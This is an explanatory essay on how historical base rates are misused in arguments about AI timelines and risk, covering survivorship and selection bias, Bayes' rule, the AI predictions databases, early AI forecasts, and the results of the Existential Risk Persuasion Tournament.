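# Misread Historical Base Rates in Arguments about AI Timelines and Risk

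## What a base rate is and how a historical record can mislead

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on historical base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of a stated kind. If 30 of the last 100 bridges in a region opened late, the base rate of late opening there is 30%. The 100 bridges are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate.

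In the AI debate, people use such counts to argue about when human-level AI will arrive and how large the existential risk from AI is. Human-level AI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. (Writers also speak of artificial general intelligence, AGI, or high-level machine intelligence, HLMI, and their definitions differ.) An AI timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI, or a stated milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Sceptics of short timelines cite decades of failed predictions and the slow spread of earlier technologies. People who think the danger is overblown cite past scares that came to nothing. Others cite the long acceleration of economic growth as a reason to expect upheaval soon.

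An outside-view forecast is based on the record of similar cases, while an inside-view forecast is based on the details and causes of the case itself. An engineer who predicts when a bridge will open by adding up the weeks each stage should take is using the inside view. A clerk who looks up how late the last hundred bridges opened is using the outside view, and doesn't need to know anything about bridges. AI researchers, economists and superforecasters (people selected by researchers for their accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions) have all published forecasts about AI, and they rely on the two views in different proportions.

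### Where the outside view works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the classic argument for starting from the record in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They described a "planning fallacy" in which people underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they have seen similar projects run late, and often even when they are penalized for underestimating. They blamed the inside view itself. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Planners ignore each mishap because it is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 10% each, the chance of at least one is 65%. The record of finished buildings already includes the effects of such mishaps, even those nobody would think to list.

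The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg retells an example from Kahneman's own experience in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). A team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel guessed that it needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

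Public works provide a much larger record. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries with the estimates decision makers had when they chose to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

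Reference class forecasting uses a record like this to set a budget. The forecaster picks a class of comparable finished projects, works out the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. The UK government began to require such corrections for large transport schemes in 2004. Flyvbjerg explains that, under the government's original figures, planners who expected a motorway to cost £100 million had to budget £132 million to have an 80% chance of staying within the budget.

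Researchers still argue about why the estimates are so low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put it down mainly to lying, by promoters who want their projects approved. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, describe a rival camp that blames complexity and honest error. The correction can work without an answer, so long as whatever caused the past overruns is still at work in the next project. In their review of 61 studies, Cantarelli and colleagues found results that were mixed but favourable on the whole. One of the studies found that the method beat its rivals only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Resemblance has a price, though, because the more closely a forecaster matches the cases, the fewer of them are left to count. (Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem: any case belongs to many classes, and the frequencies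 differ.)

Kahneman and Tversky thought some forecasts could not be made this way. They called many prediction problems "essentially unique" because there were no relevant past cases to draw on. One of their examples was predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive looks much more like that problem than like making a forecast about a stretch of motorway.

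### Four faults in historical records

Historical arguments about AI mostly lack the advantages of the motorway record, and four faults recur in them.

A historical record can mislead by including only the cases that lasted or succeeded, which is called survivorship bias. Suppose that 100 start-ups each raise $1 million. Eighty go bankrupt and return nothing, and the other 20 return $3 million each. A survey of the firms still in business would show that their investors tripled their money, but investors as a group put in $100 million and got back $60 million. Kahneman's curriculum expert avoided this bias by mentioning the teams that gave up. A list of finished curricula would have shown that they took seven to ten years, but not that some teams never finished.

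Survivorship bias is one kind of selection effect, a distortion that occurs when some cases are more likely than others to enter the record. Selection can also favour failures. Suppose experts make 200 forecasts and half come true. Journalists write about 60 of the 100 failures, because failures are more amusing, and 15 of the 100 successes. Someone who counts only the forecasts in the press would find a failure rate of 80% instead of 50%. In the extreme form, called an observation selection effect, some outcomes, such as human extinction, would leave nobody to record them.

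An average can mislead even when the historical record is complete. A town that grew by 0.1% a year for 900 years and by 2% a year for the next 100 grew by 0.29% a year on average. That rate describes neither period and is a poor guess for next year.

The problem is worse with heavy-tailed quantities, for which rare extreme values make up much of the total. Suppose floods cost a valley $1 million a year for 99 years of a century and $901 million in the other year. The average over the century is $10 million a year. An insurer with records of only the 50 years that include the large flood will correctly calculate an average of $19 million a year for that period, while an insurer with records of only the other 50 years will correctly calculate $1 million.

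Olympic cost overruns follow the same pattern as the floods. *Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2020) found usable figures on overruns for 19 of the 30 Games between 1960 and 2016. The average overrun was 172% and the median 118%. Montreal in 1976 overran by 720%, and without it the average drops to about 142%. The worst case so far can also be exceeded by a wide margin. The 2014 Sochi Games cost more than all the earlier Winter Games in the data combined. Software projects show the same pattern. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) covers 5,303 IT projects. Their median overrun was 0%, but the average was 42% even after excluding the top and bottom 5% of projects, so a large portfolio of IT projects runs over budget even though the typical project does not.

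A third problem is that the new case may differ from the cases in the record. Suppose that 30 of 100 wooden bridges on a river fell within twenty years, 27 from rot and three in floods, and that an engineer now proposes a steel bridge. The 30% base rate doesn't apply to it, because steel does not rot. The 3% rate from floods may well still apply, but the record contains no information about metal fatigue. The risk to the steel bridge could be lower or higher than 30%, and we can tell which part of the record still applies only by asking why the wooden bridges fell.

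Even transport planners disagree about how far to take this. A panel under the economist Tony Venables argued in the UK government's *Transport Appraisal Review* that corrections for optimism are "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects", since geology, permissions and complexity affect costs. Flyvbjerg is stricter, and would allow a smaller correction only to managers with evidence that they estimate costs much better than their predecessors did. There is good reason to be strict, because over-optimistic planners also believe that "our project is different". Anyone who claims that the past does not apply should at least name the cause that has changed, as one can with the switch from wood to steel.

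Clerical errors can also mislead, either because a source is wrong or because someone repeats it wrongly. For example, a survey of 60 projects might find that clients abandoned 12 and that another 30 finished late. A journalist who counts both groups as failures would report a failure rate of 70%, although clients abandoned only 20% of the projects. If ten books then cite the article, the figure appears to have ten sources.

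Real documents contain slips of this kind. One table in the UK government's 2020 update gives an average overrun in running costs of 70% for roads and 1% for railways, but a later table gives 23% for roads and 70% for railways. The first table is probably right. The average for all projects should lie between the road and railway averages, and in the first table it does, at 23%. In the later table it is 1%, below both, so the figures have probably slipped by a row. A planner who copied the railway figure from the later table would expect an overrun of 70% instead of 1%.

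Quotations can also be credited to the wrong person. In *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*, Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier credit Kahneman's 2011 book with calling reference class forecasting "the single most important piece of advice" on accurate forecasting, but Flyvbjerg had used the same words as his own in a 2006 paper. Kahneman may well have agreed with them, but the two passages shouldn't be counted as independent endorsements.

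### How a base rate combines with other evidence

A sound base rate still has to share the forecast with whatever the forecaster knows about the case at hand. For quantities, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a compromise. An editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. Shown two manuscripts, the editor could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guesswork would manage 50%, so they rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect foresight. The forecast then moves 60% of the way from the class average to the editor's hunch:

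4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no foresight at all should forecast 4,000 for every book.

For outcomes that either happen or do not, the tool is Bayes' rule. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking the evidence in question into account. A likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if a given hypothesis is true. In its handiest form the rule is

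odds after the evidence = prior odds × (likelihood if the claim is true ÷ likelihood if it is false).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 past railway lines opened on the promised date. The base rate of punctuality is 5%, or odds of 1:19, which can serve as the prior for a new line. A month before its promised date, the new line has trial trains running along its full length. Suppose that 80% of the punctual lines and 4% of the late ones had reached that stage a month before their promised dates. This evidence is 20 times as likely for a punctual line as for a late one, so the odds rise to 20:19, a probability of 51%. Counting the lines directly gives the same answer, since 40 punctual lines and 38 late ones had trial trains running, and 40 out of 78 is 51%. Now suppose that inspectors have also signed the new line's safety certificate, and that this evidence is equally strong and independent of the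 trial trains, given whether the line opens on time. The odds rise to 400:19, a probability of just over 95%.

So two strong observations can raise a forecast from 5% to 95%, and a person who still quotes the base rate after seeing them is ignoring evidence. Weak evidence changes the forecast much less. If trial trains were only twice as likely on punctual lines, seeing them would raise the 5% to just under 10%. If the inspectors always sign once trial trains are running, and never before, the certificate adds no further evidence. Many disputes over whether a new AI result matters are about how many times more likely the result is if human-level AI is near than if it is far off.

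Kahneman and Tversky distinguished "base rate", which describes a kind of data, from "prior", which describes a stage in learning. A base rate makes a good prior when the reference class is sound and the forecaster knows little else. There is some evidence that adding a model of the specific case to such a prior reduces error. In simulated decisions that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, forecasts that combined the two had smaller errors than forecasts that used either alone.

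### Questions to ask of any record

A reader can find the faults in a historical record by asking what the compilers counted, who collected the record, what it could not have included, and what conclusion follows once those faults are corrected.

The railway figures show how to apply these questions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured overruns against the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Promoters object that overruns would look smaller against later estimates, which use better information. The team collected some of the data itself, took the rest from earlier studies, and chose projects by whether cost data existed. It found 343 projects and rejected 85 because their data were too poor. Abandoned projects could not be included because they have no final cost, and owners embarrassed by an overrun had a reason to withhold their data. Both gaps probably make the record look better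 than it should.

The reference class has also grown, from 46 rail projects in the British guidance of 2004 to 355 in UK government figures by 2020. In 2004, planners had to add 40% to a budget for an even chance of staying within it. By 2020 the median overrun was 19%, though differences of method may explain some of that fall. The addition needed for an 80% chance hardly changed, rising from 57% to 60%. Railways still tend to cost more than their promoters promise, and the risk of a large overrun is about the same as in 2004. But the size of the typical overrun is uncertain by a factor of two, even with hundreds of finished projects to count.

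## The claim that AI researchers have always predicted too much too soon

Sceptics of short AI timelines often start by arguing that experts have said since the 1950s that human-level AI is about 20 years away. The dates keep passing without it, they say, so today's forecasts deserve a heavy discount. Their reference class is past forecasts of human-level AI, and the base rate of success is zero.

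Every forecast of human-level AI that has come due so far has failed, but this is weaker evidence that researchers predict too early than it seems, because any forecast that comes due before human-level AI arrives has to fail. Suppose that in 1960 each of 99 researchers names a different year between 1961 and 2059 for some invention, and that it arrives in 2010, the middle year. By the end of 2009, 49 of the forecasts have come due and all 49 were too early, although the group's median forecast is exactly right.

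If experts say "20 years" in every decade, whatever the evidence, they are as likely to say it when AI is near as when it is far off, so by Bayes' rule their forecast leaves the odds unchanged. That is a reason to ignore the forecast, but not to expect AI later than one otherwise would, which is the conclusion sceptics usually draw. Anyone who wants to add years to current forecasts has to show that past ones tended to be too early, and by roughly how much.

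### A database of 95 predictions

In the early 2010s, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*.

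Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. Some cases needed a judgement call. For instance, "within thirty years" could be a range or an end date.

The experts' predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between two experts were common. This spread shows that many individual forecasts were poor, because if one expert predicts 2020 and another predicts 2070, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. It doesn't show whether the group as a whole predicted dates that were too early or too late.

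There was some truth in the "20 years" stereotype. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, more than in any other period of that length, but nearly two thirds fell outside that range. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern among experts weak evidence of a preference for such dates.

They also tested a popular theory known as the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later cleaned up the database and ran another check, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. If the law held, older people would predict fewer years until AI than younger people.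 The correlation between age and predicted years was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala then looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had much the same spread of waiting times as the rest, so they concluded that newer predictions might well share the errors of the old ones. This comparison is weak because long-range predictions had little chance of being counted as failures. A prediction made in 1990, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 22 years away.

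The sceptics have better evidence in the cleaned database, which AI Impacts cut from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that weren't about general AI. All six of its predictions from before 1980 expected AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole set, and the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 64. If later predictors had stuck to the same calendar dates as earlier ones, the number of years they gave would have shrunk. Instead, the correlation between the year a prediction was made and the number of years it gave was slightly positive, at 0.13. The predicted dates therefore did move later, but most of the 65 predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they provide little evidence about a habit that supposedly goes back to the 1950s.

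### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts found the error after Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. The finding was damaging because, if years of work on AI make no difference to someone's forecast, there is little reason to listen to experts.

The first clue was that the public spreadsheet didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. It had eight columns on how each person had reached the prediction, including "outside view", "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" column had 62 predictions marked and 33 unmarked, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala's paper gives for predictions by experts and non-experts. No other column could plausibly have served as a list of experts, and Sotala suggested that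 someone must have read this one that way. Both authors agreed that the finding rested on an error.

"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model of computer power therefore counted as a "non-expert". Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they gave reasons on one occasion but not another. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while the magazine journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. AI Impacts found about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, and 30 entries that were doubtful for other reasons.

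The error leaves the original claim without support, but it doesn't prove that experts and laypeople differ, because the two columns overlapped a good deal. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation, separating AGI researchers from other AI researchers. The table lists his figures alongside the median dates in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
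|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | about 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are very small (the last column has only six futurists and six "others"), but they appear to differ. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". It was about twice as strong among AGI researchers as among other AI researchers, nearly three quarters of whom gave a different answer. So "AI is 20 years away" was mostly the view of people who had chosen to work on AGI or to write about the future.

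### How early dates get into the record

Some of the bias came from how people recorded predictions. In a well-known bet, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor holds that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil holds that one will. (To pass, a computer has to converse so well that judges take it for a person.) AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that the database listed a prediction by Kurzweil, the optimist, but none by Kapor.

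AI Impacts tried to remove such cases, but the same thing can happen undetectably. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe it and the other five will leave it out, so a researcher who later searches the books for predictions will find five early dates and no late ones.

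Predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon are also more likely to be published. People tend to announce opinions that will surprise others, and someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write a book than someone who expects it in a hundred. To estimate this effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, since surveys also collect answers from people who would never have volunteered one. In about half of the seven surveys, the median date was later than in comparable statements, by up to 23 years. In the rest, it was about the same. AI Impacts roughly estimates that this bias makes the median published date less than ten years too early.

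A larger bias may come from who becomes an expert. People who think AI is hopeless rarely make a career of it, and those who think human-level AI is centuries away have little reason to specialise in AGI. Even if everyone in the field reasons well, their average forecast will be earlier than that of a random group who have learned the same facts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers at about two decades, with several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. These gaps are upper limits on the bias, because AGI researchers may also know something the others don't. The bias matters because AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000 in the cleaned database.

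AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) names publication bias and the self-selection of optimists as the only plausible large biases the project knows of. Both are good reasons to assume a later date than the one an enthusiast volunteers. But they also weaken the claim that AI researchers have always predicted too much too soon. If the record consists mostly of people who predicted the earliest dates, their failures are weaker evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believed.

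It is also unclear how to apply a two-decade correction to a short forecast. The median AGI researcher predicted 2033 and the median AI researcher outside AGI predicted 2051. If we date their predictions to 2006, the middle of the period in which they made them, the first group expected to wait 27 years and the second 45. The second group's wait was 18 years longer, or 1.7 times as long. If someone now expects human-level AI in five years, adding 18 years gives 23 years, while multiplying by 1.7 gives about eight. We can't tell from the data which correction is right, and the choice matters far more for a five-year forecast than for the forecasts in the database.

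### The quotations behind the legend

Most people who cite AI researchers' record of predictions know it from a few quotations rather than from a database. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser traced many of these quotations to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI risk research that wanted to know how much to discount current forecasts.

One of the most popular examples comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Simon was discussing which jobs people would hold in 1980. He expected them to keep the jobs where they had a comparative advantage, meaning those in which machines outperformed them least, such as manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have had human-level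 AI in mind. That seems a little generous. Simon didn't expect machines to take every job, but he did say they would be technically capable of doing so, and in 1980 they were nowhere near that capable.

A second quotation is much less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran Darrach's article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. The article quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. As soon as it appeared, Minsky denied saying this. He wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach imagined Shakey exploring the moon alone for months, when it could barely manage a straight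 corridor.

Minsky's denial isn't conclusive either. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take anything from four to 400 years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find for this dates from 1981. The sceptics don't need the *Life* quotation, because Minsky wrote in a 1967 book that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

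The searchers found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power to the level of the human brain. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. Companies made money from them, but few people saw them as a step towards general intelligence. At a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers warned against the excitement and introduced the phrase "AI winter" to describe the collapse that inflated expectations could bring.

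The claim that experts have said "20 years" for seven decades has almost no evidence for two of those decades. The recorded predictions also come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions in the cleaned database came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser gives these groups 5, 18 and 23 predictions and lists 29 as "other", for a total of 75. The last figure should probably be 19, which fits both the total of 65 and the 70%.) MIRI, which paid for the search, had close ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Searchers with friends in machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

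### What the early leaders got wrong

Some of AI's founders did predict too much too soon. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

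In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared Simon's predictions with what programs could do. Simon and two colleagues had announced a chess program in 1958, and in 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat it in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved simple geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but machines were not doing so by that date. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and the results were poor.

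Dreyfus found that in each area a dramatic early success was followed by unexpected difficulty. He quoted an explanation by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had reviewed the work on translation. Researchers had solved many problems in the first year and assumed they would soon solve the few that remained, but they had solved the simplest ones first. In effect, the optimists had extrapolated from a biased sample of problems.

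Dreyfus also argued that the remaining problems were of a different kind. A good chess player notices the part of the board that matters without searching through every move, and a reader understands an ambiguous sentence without listing every possible meaning. The programs of the time had to search and list, and the number of possibilities grew explosively as the task got bigger. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the report, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

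Dreyfus also went too far. He thought significant progress on the harder tasks would require "computers of an entirely different sort", but it came on digital computers. One of them beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

Other people at the time also avoided the founders' mistake. Claude Shannon, who created information theory and attended the 1956 conference that launched the field, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried and failed to make John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, more optimistic. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours of reading, but would have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

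These critics took the inside view. They looked at which problems the programs had solved and asked why the others were harder. A sceptic today can make the same kind of case, but it has to be about today's systems. Simon's error in 1957 doesn't show that current AI has solved only the easier problems.

### The 1972 survey

The best evidence on what ordinary researchers believed in the early decades is a survey that the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field answered it in 1972. One question was when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post that Stuart Armstrong wrote on Sotala's behalf, gives the counts. Of the 63 who answered that question, nobody chose five years, one chose ten and 16 chose 20. Another 20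 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50.

In the Michie survey, 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and the rest expected it later. The summary in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* overstates their caution by saying that almost all of them expected to wait more than 20 years. The median answer was 50 years. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) notes that this was a longer wait than in almost every survey over the following four decades, when the typical median was 30 to 40 years. The options were coarse, though, and some of the people who chose 50 years might have said 35 if they could.

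Grace, who works at AI Impacts, also pointed out that the usual evidence is lopsided. The original MIRI database held only eleven other predictions from before 1980, while this one survey collected 63 answers. But the database listed the whole survey as a single prediction, then accidentally listed it again under the names of two researchers who had cited it. Counting entries would therefore have given the 63 computer scientists surveyed only as much weight as two people.

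The survey came 16 years after the field began, so it doesn't show whether rank-and-file researchers shared Simon's hopes in 1957. By 1972 many had seen their own programs disappoint. They may also have had reasons to sound cautious. In June of that year Michie and nine others met in Italy to discuss the possible threats from machine intelligence, and declared it too early to speculate about the effects of their work on society. A historical study of the meeting, *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, argues that this was disingenuous and that threats to their funding were part of the motive. The same worry could have led some survey respondents to give later dates, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

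The 17 people who expected human-level AI by 1992 were wrong. The 20 who chose 50 years, or 2022, were also too early, but if human-level AI arrives before 2030, their answer, which was the median in 1972, will have been off by less than eight years. The other 26 could still turn out to be right or too pessimistic, so the survey fits poorly with the claim that AI researchers have always predicted too much too soon.

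### Radiologists and driverless cars

Sceptics often add more recent misses to the list, including one by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

The ten years are now up, and Hinton's prediction was plainly bad career advice. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, July 2026) reported that the number of radiologists working in the United States had grown by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 openings in May 2026.

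But the number of jobs is a poor measure of what AI can do. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and in some cases carry out procedures, so a machine that reads scans takes over only part of their work. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, however good the software is. Demand for scans has also grown as the population has aged. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, but even for that his prediction seems to have been too early. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and in some cases draft a first interpretation. Wu still presents them as help for a radiologist, who must be able to tell when the machine is wrong.

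Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton's prediction is irrelevant to it. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, point to a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, while Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images. A shortage of technologists would be just as likely if AI read every scan perfectly.

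Early predictions about driverless cars were wrong in a similar way. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. They didn't, and General Motors later shut down the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise. But the technology does work, despite the missed date. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now carries passengers on city streets with nobody at the wheel, and its published safety data show fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Its cars run only inside areas the company has marked out, however, so they are still far from replacing drivers everywhere.

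Both cases are good evidence that AI takes longer to change an industry than its enthusiasts expect, because rules and payment systems slow adoption and a system that works in selected places may not yet work everywhere. They are weaker evidence about how soon AI will be able to do a given task, and weaker still as a base rate, since people remember these two predictions because they failed. Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the average estimate of the time left until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 50 years to five in four years.

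## Forecasting tournaments and surveys that underestimated AI progress

Since 2016, several organisations have asked people to put dates and numbers on AI progress, and have later checked some of the answers. In the best-known results, AI progressed faster than forecast. People who expect human-level AI soon use these results to make the reverse of the sceptics' argument. They say that forecasters keep underestimating AI, so today's forecasts should move earlier.

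### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other risks. (Two later posts, Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and one by the Forecasting Research Institute on the risk forecasts, swap the two numbers.)

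The tournament had four stages. Participants made individual forecasts, then revised them in teams, and each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments. The organisers gave prizes for good rationales. They couldn't pay for accuracy on questions about 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants earned bonuses for correctly predicting one another's forecasts. This method rewards careful thought about what other careful people will conclude, but it can't penalise a mistake that everybody shares.

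The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. They disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%, about eight times as high. Months of argument changed few minds. (A 2023 exchange that the Forecasting Research Institute arranged between 22 people on opposite sides had an even wider gap, 20% against 0.12%, for existential catastrophe caused by AI.)

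The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. Wording probably affects superforecasters and experts less, but the gap between their estimates of 0.38% and 3% is less than one order of magnitude.

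### Past failures as a reason for late dates

Participants in the tournament also forecast when "advanced AI" would exist. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered.

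At least four teams cited the record of failed AI predictions to defend late dates or low risks. On a question about AI risk, one team reported that its less worried members "point out that AI development has missed forecast attainment points before". The same team called predictions in general "wildly optimistic" to support a probability near zero of Bostrom's announcement by 2030 and 15–40% by 2050. On the question about advanced AI, it gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as an example and cited two Wikipedia articles as its only references for the AI record. Another team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts "have erred on the side of extreme optimism". A third contrasted the impressive models of the previous year or two with about 75 years of optimistic predictions. A fourth mentioned "previous bold claims on impending AGI", by Kurzweil among others, that had proved wrong.

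So some of the best forecasters available were relying on the legend about AI researchers' predictions, even though AI Impacts had documented the legend's weaknesses years earlier. They also had a competing, more recent base rate available, since one team noted that machine-learning research had recently been reaching milestones "faster than expected".

The rationales don't show how much the old failures changed anyone's forecast. Hadshar's collection shows that the teams also gave inside-view reasons. Some thought larger models would not be enough without new breakthroughs, and some thought training data would run out. One compared AI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work.

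### The scores in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes on four tests of AI.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
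| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. We can use Bayes' rule to estimate roughly how much this should raise our trust in the experts. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', and the other three results were between 2.2 and 3.5 times as likely. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only about two to four. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65, which would be strong evidence.

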